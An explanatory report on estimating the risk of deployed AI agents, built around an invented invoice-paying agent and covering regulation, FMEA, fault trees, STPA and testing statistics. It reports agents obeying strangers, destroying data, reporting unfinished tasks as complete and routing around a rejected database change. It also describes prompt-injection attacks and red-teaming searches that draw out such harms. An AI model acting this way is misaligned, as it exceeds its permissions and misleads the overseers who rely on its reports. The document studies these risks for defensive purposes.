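# Estimating the likelihood and magnitude of harm from deployed AI agents

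## What organisations are asked to estimate

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, code or payments. For example, a chatbot can explain an overdue bill, while an agent can find the bill in an inbox, check it against the order and pay it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) use a similar definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document describes agents as systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal", with software around the model that gives them tools and some discretion in using them.

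Companies and public bodies let agents work on their accounts and deal with their customers and suppliers, so an agent's mistake can do damage far from the person who started the task. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies have responded by asking for estimates of how likely each harm is and how large it would be. Engineers make these estimates for power stations, and insurers for cars, using methods that took decades to develop. Nobody yet has such a method for agents that can take many kinds of action with effects outside the organisation.

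Marlow Supplies, an invented wholesaler, uses an agent to pay about 50,000 invoices a year. The agent reads incoming mail, compares each invoice with the purchase order and sends the money through the company's bank. Marlow's managers want to know what this could cost the company. They also need to know what it could cost third parties, meaning people or organisations that the agent affects but that never chose to use it. The answer depends on the whole deployment, which consists of the model and its tools, permissions, users and safeguards. For example, removing a $500 limit on each payment would change the risk considerably, even with the same model.

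### Risk as likelihood and magnitude

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, defines it in almost the same way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Springlex, *Article 9 Risk management system*, an unofficial annotated copy). General management standards define risk more broadly. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in any organisation, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including positive effects, while safety standards use the word only for harm.

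Likelihood, in the safety sense, is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period or amount of use. The same percentage can describe very different risks depending on that period or amount. At Marlow, a 2% chance of loss per payment would mean a thousand losses a year on average, while a 2% chance per year would mean one loss every fifty years. Magnitude is the size of the harm if it occurs, measured in money, injuries, people affected or another stated unit.

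Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, who worked on nuclear plant safety, gave the fuller definition that risk analysts still use. In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), they argued that a risk analyst answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, *s*, with a probability, *p*, and a consequence, *x*. Risk is the complete set of these triplets, ⟨*s*, *p*, *x*⟩. For an agent, a harm scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from the agent's action to a loss for someone.

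Many organisations compress the set into one figure, the expected loss. They multiply each probability by its consequence and add up the products. Kaplan and Garrick objected to treating that product as the risk itself, because it puts a rare disaster and a common nuisance on the same footing. Two scenarios at Marlow, with invented figures, have the same expected loss:

| Harm scenario | Likelihood | Magnitude | Expected loss per year |
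|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice and Marlow never recovers the money | About 200 times a year | $500 each time | $100,000 |
| The agent accepts a fraudster's bank details and sends a run of large payments to them | 2% chance in a year | $5 million | $100,000 |

If the duplicate payments occur independently of one another, they will cost Marlow between about $86,000 and $114,000 in 19 years out of 20, which the finance department can budget for. The fraud also averages $100,000 a year, but it costs nothing in 98 years out of 100 and $5 million in each of the other two. A company that could not survive losing $5 million has reason to cap the agent's payments or buy insurance, regardless of the average loss.

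Marlow's managers can also learn less from experience about the fraud than about the duplicate payments. After one year they have some 200 duplicate payments to count. Ten years without the fraud would have a probability of 82% if its true chance were 2% a year and 60% if it were 5%, so that record would hardly help them tell which chance was right.

Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to keep the whole distribution. The analyst sorts the scenarios by size and plots, for every amount of loss, the probability of losing at least that much. On Marlow's curve, duplicate payments contribute almost nothing beyond $200,000, but the fraud keeps the probability at 2% up to $5 million. Corporate practice preserves some of this structure. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide to enterprise risk management, recommends that organisations describe separate scenarios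 by their effect on the company's assets and document the likelihood and impact of each.

### Who asks for estimates, and in what words

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI systems. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under MAP 5.1 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), organisations identify and document the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", including beneficial impacts. NIST says they should draw on the use they expect, the record of AI systems in comparable settings, published incident reports, comments from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, and "other data". For Marlow, that would mean its forecast of invoices, other firms' experience with payment agents, published accounts of agents that went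 wrong, and complaints from suppliers. NIST leaves organisations to decide how to weigh these different kinds of evidence against each other or turn them into a probability.

This estimate has more influence than its place in a long list suggests, because it is made early. Most users of the framework start with the map items, which inform a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under the measure heading, organisations then choose metrics "starting with the most significant AI risks" and document the risks that they cannot measure. If Marlow's managers rate a harm too low at the start, they may therefore never choose a metric that could reveal the mistake. To address this, NIST wants organisations to repeat the process as use and context change.

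On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term several US agencies now use in their documents on AI. NIST's artwork for the new framework keeps the four headings. MAP 5.1 is the finished wording while the successor remains a draft.

In the European Union, the law requires such estimates, though from a narrower group. Article 9 of the AI Act binds providers of high-risk AI systems, broadly the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must run a risk management system throughout the product's life, including "the estimation and evaluation of the risks" that may emerge in intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must test the AI system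 against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have set beforehand, and reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". The duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it might not cover a weakness in Marlow's own routine for approving payments.

These obligations have not begun. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for many high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Paying a wholesaler's invoices is not an Annex III use, so Article 9 would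 probably not apply to Marlow's agent even then.

A different part of the Act governs companies that make general-purpose models, the kind on which most agents run. The EU's Code of Practice gives them one way to comply, though they may demonstrate compliance by other means, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models and large-scale harms. It does not cover the AI systems that others build from those models. According to analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, a provider writes risk scenarios, models how each might unfold after release, tests the model, and then estimates the probability and severity of every systemic risk it has identified. Providers' legal obligations began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement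 beginning a year later.

California's legislators took a different approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and publish summaries of those assessments when they release a new frontier model.

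The statute defines that risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight;
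- evasion of control by the developer or user.

The legislators thus fixed the magnitude to the dollar and left the likelihood to two adjectives.

Of these four texts, only NIST's voluntary framework covers deployers like Marlow. The others assign the estimate to whoever made the model or system. Regulators may also question deployers in the industries they supervise. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a framework for US bank examiners that covers banks' use of agents in payments and other activities (OCC, 2026). It includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers.

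None of this provides a procedure for producing the estimate. The Code comes closest, and Ziosi and colleagues list the formats it allows: a score such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, percentage ranges paired with ranges of damage in euros, or a full probability distribution. A provider could therefore meet the formal requirement with a single word. International AI standards do not provide a procedure either, since most predate general-purpose systems and address AI with a narrow function.

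There is a reasonable case for giving organisations so much latitude. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) notes that evaluation methods vary widely between fields and that many of their components suit only one application. NIST also acknowledged in 2023 that experts lacked consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. If a regulator prescribed a weak method, unreliable estimates would gain official backing. But latitude also makes estimates hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers apply their own risk thresholds so unevenly that regulators and users struggle to understand the risks or the decisions behind them. They note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

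### What an established method relies on

Nuclear engineering has a method for calculating the likelihood of accidents that AI deployers lack. Ziosi and colleagues describe two kinds of diagram that nuclear analysts combine. A fault tree works back from an accident to its possible causes, and an event tree works forward from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. Once the analysts know how often each part fails, they can calculate the likelihood of an accident with simple arithmetic. As an invented example, suppose a plant loses outside power once in ten years and its backup generator fails to start one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the plant loses all power about once in a thousand years.

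That calculation depends on five conditions. The engineers can write a finite list of the ways the equipment fails. They have a unit of exposure, an amount of use over which to count failures, such as years of operation for the power line and attempted starts for the generator. The plant changes slowly enough for last year's failure rate to hold next year. Similar generators elsewhere provide comparable past cases. Finally, operators report all failures, including the embarrassing ones.

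Listing possible failures is much harder for an open-ended agent. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, an agent has 10²⁰ possible sequences of action. Nearly all of them are harmless or will never happen, but nobody can inspect them one by one to find the exceptions. Some harmful sequences need no attacker or bad instruction, and NIST, NSA and CISA have a separate category for incidents in which an agent breaches its operator's controls although neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to. Kaplan and Garrick proposed that analysts add a final entry to their list for every scenario they had not thought of. That entry can stay small for a generator, but it may account for much of the risk from an agent with email, a web browser and the ability to write code. Marlow can shrink the entry by removing some of the agent's tools.

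The best unit of exposure depends on the harm being estimated. Suppose Marlow's agent makes 16 duplicate payments in a month of 400 tasks and 4,000 payments, or one per 25 tasks and one per 250 payments. The next month, the company sends its invoices in larger batches, so the same 4,000 payments take only 200 tasks. The forecast is now 8 duplicates using the rate per task and 16 using the rate per payment. Payments are easy to count and are the better unit for this harm, but they don't work for harms that involve no payment, such as an agent disclosing confidential prices when it answers suppliers' emails.

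The system also changes over time. The model's supplier may replace it with a new version, and Marlow's own staff may rewrite the agent's instructions or connect it to another database. After each change, the old record describes a somewhat different agent. NIST adds that some risks are dormant at first and grow as a system adapts, and that laboratory conditions may differ from those in real use. Marlow also cannot simply rely on the model developer's figures, because the developer may not disclose how it measured risk, or may have measured something that has little to do with invoices.

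Comparable past cases are plentiful for some harms and missing for others. Marlow's ledger will soon contain hundreds of duplicate payments but few or no $5 million frauds. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are thinnest for improbable, severe harms. The company could use its former payment clerks' recorded error rate instead, but NIST warns that such human baselines are difficult to construct because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. For example, a clerk who had paid one forged invoice might hesitate over the second, while an agent that had accepted the new bank details could pay forty in an afternoon.

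Incident reporting is weakest where Marlow most needs to learn from other people's experience. The main public collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, depend on voluntary contributions, which Ziosi and colleagues contrast with the mandatory systems of other safety-critical industries. More than 400 people attended a workshop on incident management in May 2026, and the resulting report, which NIST announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists the sharing of incident information as future work. Even a single company's records can be incomplete. If the agent sends a small supplier's money to the wrong account and a colleague corrects it three weeks later, Marlow's books show that the invoice was paid late but not that the supplier missed its payroll.

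## Defining the deployment and listing the ways it can cause harm

Before Marlow's managers attach a probability to anything, they have to write down which agent they mean, what it can reach, and over what period and for whom they are counting losses. With invented details, their description looks like this:

| Item | Marlow's entry |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version from an outside supplier |
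| Instructions | The standing instructions in force on the first day of the period |
| Tools | Supplier mailbox, supplier database, purchase orders, bank payments |
| Permissions | Read and send email, create and edit supplier records, pay any invoice that matches an order |
| Users | Six finance staff, plus anyone who can write to the supplier mailbox |
| Safeguards | Automatic matching of invoices to orders; a clerk who reviews changes of bank details each afternoon |
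| Period | One year |
| Exposure | 200,000 tasks, of which about 50,000 end in a payment |
| Losses counted | Marlow's own and, separately, those of suppliers and other third parties |

Marlow now counts the handling of each incoming email, from opening to final action, as one task, rather than each batch of invoices. If each payment independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of going to a wrong account, Marlow would have a 39% chance of at least one such error in the one-year period and a 92% chance over five years.

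*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors record much the same information, including whether the estimate covers a single build of a model or a product line with its future versions. If Marlow's estimate covers one build and the supplier replaces that build in June, the estimate stops applying then. An estimate for the product line would last longer, but tests of today's version would be weaker evidence for it.

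The description should include the agent's instructions because they steer what it does. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on email agents, also distinguishes agents that act on messages from assistants that only tell a person whether a message looks safe. If Marlow used the same model only to flag suspicious invoices, a clerk would still make each decision.

The last row of the table can exclude whole harms from the estimate. If Marlow counted only its own losses, it might leave out the harm to a supplier that it paid three weeks late. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), which applied two safety-engineering methods to the development of image generators, cautions that the results can differ drastically with the chosen scope.

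### Three scenarios written out

A harm scenario has to be specific enough that someone can estimate its steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) says a scenario should name the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard may succeed or fail, and the final harm.

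In Marlow's payment scenario, a fraudster takes over the mailbox of one of Marlow's largest suppliers and writes from the genuine address that the supplier has changed banks. The agent can edit bank details, so it updates the record. The clerk may catch the change by phoning the supplier. Otherwise the agent pays the supplier's open invoices into the fraudster's account, and Marlow still owes the supplier the money.

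The data scenario does not require an attacker. Two suppliers have similar names, and a salesperson at one of them asks for a copy of its price agreement. The agent opens the wrong record and sends the competitor's agreement instead. Nobody reviews outgoing email, so the mistake isn't caught. The salesperson now knows what price to beat, and the other supplier loses next year's contract. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak by a calendar agent. The agent moves a work meeting that clashes with the user's medical appointment, and its email to the user's colleagues reveals the nature of the appointment.

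In the records scenario, the agent merges two entries for the same supplier and copies another firm's late deliveries into the merged entry. Everything keeps working, and four months later Marlow's buyers see these deliveries in the record, drop the supplier and give it a bad reference when another wholesaler asks.

There is some evidence that such corruption happens. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. The best models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions, through occasional severe errors that came without warning. Marlow can't use 25% as its own rate, because newer models have since come out and its agent mostly changes single fields.

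### Part by part, backward and forward

People who write scenarios from memory tend to write the ones they have already heard of. Safety engineers have several procedures for finding others.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends this analysis beyond the model to data, tools, human procedures, attackers and governance, and, for agents, to planning and action. At Marlow, an analyst examining the bank connection would note that it can time out. If it times out after the bank has sent the money but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may pay again, which could explain many of the company's 200 duplicate payments a year.

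Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The product is neither a probability nor a sum of money. The fraud might score 8, 2 and 5, and the duplicate payments 2, 8 and 5. Both come to 80, so the score, like an expected loss, can fail to distinguish a rare, severe failure from a frequent, minor one.

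FMEA works best for failures that begin and end in one component. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of 385 faults from 40 widely used software repositories, found that failures in agent systems rarely stay within one component. In the payment scenario, no tool fails. The mailbox delivers the email, the database saves the change, and the bank sends the money to the account on record.

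To work backward with a fault tree, Marlow's analyst writes "money reaches a stranger's account" at the top and lists below it the combinations of causes that are enough to produce it. In one combination, the supplier's record contains a false account number and a clerk misses it. In another, the agent copies the account number from a forged invoice instead of the record. The clerk reviews only changes to records, so this second route has no human check. Engineers call the smallest sufficient combinations minimal cut sets and examine them first.

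An event tree runs forward through the safeguards instead. Suppose fraudsters send Marlow 20 forged changes of bank details a year, the agent accepts one in 50, and the clerk misses one in 20 of those. Marlow should then expect 20 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 0.02 successful frauds a year, or about a 2% chance of at least one. But forgeries that fool the agent are probably better than average. If the clerk misses half of them, the expected number rises to 0.2, or about an 18% chance of at least one fraud a year. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. They also point out that attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts differ from earlier ones.

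With either kind of tree, somebody has to think of the harm or the starting event. The agent may also take a path that nobody included in the tree. For instance, if the database rejects a change to a supplier's bank details, a persistent agent might create a second record for that supplier, which the clerk would never see. Wisakanto and colleagues write that AI systems in general can generate failure paths that are absent from the standard diagrams.

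### Unsafe actions when nothing is broken

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers accidents in which every part works. Analysts draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Then they consider what would happen if the controller omitted each control action, took it in the wrong circumstances, mistimed it or stopped it too soon.

The agent can cause harm by failing to update a supplier's bank details, as well as by changing them on a fraudster's request. If it dismisses a genuine notice as a forgery, Marlow pays into a closed account and the supplier goes without its money. The event tree's one-in-20 figure is also flawed, because it is based on the assumption that the clerk always reviews a change before the agent pays. The clerk reviews changes in the afternoon, but the agent can change a record at nine and use the new details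 to make a payment at ten.

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA to agents by starting with the people affected. Analysts list what each person values, the corresponding loss, the agent behaviour that could cause that loss, and a requirement that would prevent it. In the calendar example, coworkers value prompt notice, so the agent must email every attendee after each change. Doshi and colleagues then turned the requirements into exact rules about which data may go where and which tool must follow which. They propose that software outside the agent enforce these rules. In a simplified formal model, a program searched every sequence of steps up to a set length and found no violations with the rules in place. Marlow could rule out its price leak in much the same way, but someone would first have to think of the rule and write it.

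*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes that STPA does not focus on likelihood, so Marlow would have to get its likelihood estimates elsewhere. STPA does not take long, though. In *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each FMEA or STPA of one scope.

### Searching by capability, knowledge, permission and impact

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method for combining scenarios with estimates, to general-purpose AI. They start from the properties of the AI system. Assessors work through four categories: capabilities (what the system can do), domain knowledge, affordances (the inputs, access, permissions and surroundings that let it act), and impact domains (where people, society or nature could suffer harm).

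Assessors take each property in turn, imagine it at its highest plausible level for the system while holding the others fixed, and work out what harm becomes possible. They trace the chain between the property and the harm in both directions. In more thorough versions of the method, they also go through the properties in pairs.

Assessors have to consider the harm an agent can cause by succeeding at its task as well as by making errors. Suppose Marlow tells its agent to keep cash in the bank for as long as possible. The agent might work out which small suppliers never charge interest on late payments, and pay them last. Every payment would be accurate and within the agent's permissions, so an analyst looking for faulty parts could easily miss the harm to those suppliers.

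Each scenario then receives a band for likelihood and another for severity. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The highest runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. At 2% a year, Marlow's $5 million fraud falls in the second-highest band. Bands suit an assessor who has little data, but this one covers expected losses anywhere from $50,000 to $500,000 a year, so the assessor can't tell from the band alone whether an insurance policy costing $200,000 is worth buying.

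The method has six severity levels, and the lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage because the method is meant for risks to society. None of Marlow's three scenarios would normally reach that level. The company can use the method's search and likelihood bands, but it needs its own severity scale, perhaps starting at $1,000.

A lookup table turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9, and the summary shows the highest level in each group of properties. Mild scenarios therefore can't lower the level set by a serious one. However, thirty scenarios at level 4 produce the same summary level as one, although a separate matrix counts them. The spreadsheet that implements the method was an early test version in 2025. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for rare or unprecedented events are hard to validate.

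### The scenarios nobody listed

Suppose Marlow uses all of these methods and ends up with 40 scenarios. Its expected loss per year is:

expected loss = *f*₁*x*₁ + *f*₂*x*₂ + … + *f*₄₀*x*₄₀ + *R*

Here *f* is the number of times a year that a scenario is expected to occur, *x* is the average loss each time, and *R* is the expected annual loss from scenarios missing from the list. *R* cannot be negative, so if the 40 estimates are right, their sum is a minimum for the total expected loss. Adding a scenario raises that minimum but doesn't show how far the total is above it. Kaplan and Garrick gave the unlisted scenarios a separate entry, but Marlow cannot calculate its value from the other 40.

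Combinations of tools are one reason to expect a sizeable *R*. Marlow's four tools form 12 ordered pairs, which an analyst could check in a morning, but twelve tools would form 132 pairs and 1,320 ordered triples. Wisakanto and colleagues rely on known or imagined threats for combinations of three or more properties, rather than going through them one by one.

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) measured the harm that checking tools one at a time can miss. They gave agents "skills", reusable modules for particular jobs, that each looked safe alone. In one group of tests, the first skill could only find things and the second could act on them. The skills almost never led to harm when used alone, but together they led to a harmful change in the test environment in 33.6% of trials. In another group, advisory findings from one skill raised the share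 of risky requests that the agents approved from 15.7% to 27.0%. At Marlow, a summary reading "supplier confirms new account" could likewise make a risky payment more likely to be approved.

Xie and colleagues built these cases to expose the problem, so 33.6% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. They define the risk of a path as *r* = *a* × *q*, where *a* is the probability that the agent takes the path and *q* is the probability that the path then leads to harm. Marlow can estimate *q* by testing any path it has listed and estimate *a* from its records, but it has neither number for a path it has not listed.

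Whole categories can be missing too. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, argue that safety tests had concentrated on criminals who use agents against other people, and had neglected harm to the organisation that deploys the agent. They list eight kinds:

- leaked passwords and other credentials;
- exposed infrastructure;
- exposed private data;
- leaked business confidences, such as client lists or merger talks;
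- destroyed assets;
- data smuggled out through authorised tools;
- hijacking by an outsider;
- decisions beyond the agent's authority, such as the refund terms to which a chatbot committed Air Canada.

The paper's comparison with four earlier frameworks shows a smaller gap than its subtitle, "A Missing Threat Model for AI Agent Safety", suggests. Of the eight kinds of harm, only the leaking of confidential business information is absent from all four frameworks. Two of them, the ToolEmu test of risky tool use and a list of security risks from the organisation OWASP, together fully cover six of the eight. But AgentHarm, a benchmark of criminal misuse, fully covers none.

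Zhang and Jiang also show how such a gap can carry over from a list to the safeguards built from it. Their safety filter caught all 176 harmful scenarios in AgentHarm. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions to make an agent send money or forward private data, it stopped only 4 of 27 attacks, including 1 of the 10 that they classed as financial harm. A general-purpose language model caught about 60% on each benchmark, though it had an advantage on AgentDojo because it saw the attacker's goal instead of the agent's action. Zhang and Jiang mainly blame their filter's rules, which they wrote for AgentHarm's shell commands and file paths and which did not recognise a dangerous bank transfer. If Marlow tests its safeguards only on the 40 scenarios it built them for, they could also get a perfect score and still miss other harms.

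*Owner-Harm* is also incomplete, because by definition it covers only harm to the deployer. It would exclude the case of the supplier that lost business over a false delivery record, unless Marlow was harmed too.

### Reducing what remains

Marlow can shrink the remainder most directly by removing permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving an agent the least access that its current task needs. If Marlow's agent could no longer create or edit supplier records, a forged email could not redirect payments through them, and the records scenario could not occur either. Doshi and colleagues add that narrow agents are easier to secure because people can state precisely what the agents must and must not do. But the remaining permissions can still combine in unexpected ways, and even an agent that can only write emails can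 reveal a price, promise a refund or accuse a supplier of fraud.

Outside reviewers help because they know different things. A supplier's bookkeeper would probably think of the missed payroll, and a fraud investigator would probably think of the duplicate supplier record. Wisakanto and colleagues strongly recommend working in teams, with members first making their estimates independently, but warn that assessors may share the same gaps in knowledge. Reviewers who are given a ready-made list of categories can also overlook harms outside it.

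In an open-ended trial, people use the agent freely and record what goes wrong. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using and attacking agents that had email, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. The resulting eleven case studies include agents that obeyed strangers, destroyed data and passed unsafe habits to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when it was not, so Marlow should not treat its agent's reports as a safeguard. The case studies help list possible harms, but they do not show how often each would occur.

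A trial can give a rough estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. A rule that goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts this chance at about the share of incidents whose kind has appeared exactly once. If Marlow's trial produced 60 incidents and six were the only ones of their kind, about one in ten further incidents would be of a new kind. The estimate applies only to incidents from the same sort of trial and doesn't measure how much harm they would cause. If every kind had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but a kind that accounts for one in 10,000 incidents would still have a 99.4% chance of not appearing among the 60.

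The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has the same problem and treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty from doubts about a model or its inputs. Its guidance covers bounding analyses, which use pessimistic assumptions to estimate the most risk that something left out of the model could add. Marlow could do this for any omission it can name, and a cap on total payments would limit one type of loss whatever its cause. For other omissions, the guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Marlow can log every incident that fits none of its 40 scenarios and add a scenario for each. Three such incidents in the first month would show that the list was badly incomplete, but a year without any wouldn't rule out an unlisted $5 million loss that happens once in fifty years.

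## Estimating frequency from tests before release

Marlow has written down 40 scenarios but doesn't know how often any of them would happen. Before release, the most direct evidence about its own agent comes from testing. Staff can connect the agent to a copy of the mailbox and a dummy bank, give it emails to handle, and count how often it would have sent money to the wrong place. Suppose they run 3,000 tests and find no wrong payments. The true rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

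### What 3,000 clean tests support

Let *p* be the share of tasks in which the agent makes a wrong payment. It gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, so it gets through *n* independent tests cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

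*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Marlow, it gives a maximum rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The agent handles 200,000 tasks a year, so the clean tests are compatible with up to 200 wrong payments a year. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because if the rate were higher than 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 batches of 3,000 tests would be clean.

To support a claim of fewer than one wrong payment a year, Marlow would need about 600,000 tests without a failure. Each test would need a realistic email with a known correct outcome, and Marlow takes three years to receive that many emails. Finding them may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, because copies of the agent can work in parallel. A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. If staff then fixed the fault, they would need new emails for the next round of tests, because they would have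 adjusted the agent to pass the old ones.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. Suppose the grader, whether a clerk or another AI model, catches only 80% of wrong payments. The tests then bound 0.8*p* instead of *p*, so the upper bound rises from 200 wrong payments a year to 250.

Repetition among the tests can weaken the bound far more. Marlow's staff might write 100 email templates and fill in each one with 30 different sets of names and amounts. If the agent always passes or always fails on a given template, the 3,000 tests contain only 100 independent results. The bound is then about 3%, or 6,000 wrong payments a year. Results within most templates would probably be less uniform. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results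 from the same template. With 30 tests per template and a correlation of only 0.1, Marlow's 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, and the bound is about 780 wrong payments a year.

Even 3,000 independent tests may miss the scenario that worries Marlow most. Fraudsters send it about 20 forged changes of bank details a year, or one in every 10,000 emails. A random sample of 3,000 emails would have a 74% chance of containing no forgeries. It makes more sense to test separately whether the agent accepts a forgery. If the agent rejects all of 150 forged emails, the upper bound on its acceptance rate is 2%, which is the one-in-50 figure in Marlow's event tree. With 3,000 forgeries and no failures, the bound would fall to 0.1%, or one accepted forgery every 50 years. These bounds hold only if the test forgeries are as good as the ones real fraudsters will send.

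### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers reached the limits of this approach decades ago. The usual aviation standard for failures that could destroy an aircraft is less than one per billion hours. Engineers would need three billion failure-free hours of testing, by the rule of three, to support a claim that a system meets this standard. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand.

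In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish such rates. They also considered reliability growth models, which project the future failure rate from how quickly testers find and fix faults, but these still require too much testing. Another way around the problem is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the other versions can outvote one that makes an error. The calculated failure rate then depends on the versions failing independently, which is just as hard to establish. Marlow would have the same difficulty if it used a second AI model to check the first.

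Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that engineers often cannot show that critical software meets its requirements, even when it may do so. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the one-in-a-billion requirement had prompted the 1993 paper. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

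Evidence from outside the tests can help. Suppose Marlow's engineers add a rule, in ordinary software, that blocks payments to any account the clerk has not approved. They think there is a 90% chance that the rule works, in which case the agent makes one wrong payment per million tasks, and a 10% chance that it has a gap, in which case the agent makes one per thousand. They should expect an average of about 20 wrong payments a year. The agent then passes 3,000 tests. The chance of this is 99.7% if the rule works but only 5% if it has the gap. Using Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the engineers can lower their estimate of the chance of a gap from 10% to 0.6%, and the expected number of wrong payments to 1.3 a year.

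The same tests provide much less evidence about a smaller gap. If the gap let through one wrong payment per 50,000 tasks, or four a year, the agent would still pass all 3,000 tests 94% of the time. The engineers' estimate of the chance that such a gap exists would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. For faults this rare, the estimate depends almost entirely on what the engineers believed before testing. Marlow should therefore ask them for reasons that somebody else can check, such as a proof that every payment passes through the rule, or several years' records of the same rule with an earlier agent.

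### Showing that a harm can happen

A representative test resembles ordinary use so that it can measure how often the agent causes harm. Other testers try to make the agent do something harmful by repeatedly changing the input. If they succeed, they have proved that the harm is possible, and Marlow can add it to the list. But their success rate depends heavily on how long and how cleverly they searched.

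Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for harm in computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would. Their system, AutoElicit, starts with tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and uses no attackers or malicious requests. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. The agent then attempts the task, and another model examines what it did. If there was no harm, AutoElicit revises the wording and tries again, for up to ten rounds. Other models check that each version is still a realistic and innocent request. In one example, the user wanted a single account with restricted access, but the agent loosened the login settings for the whole computer.

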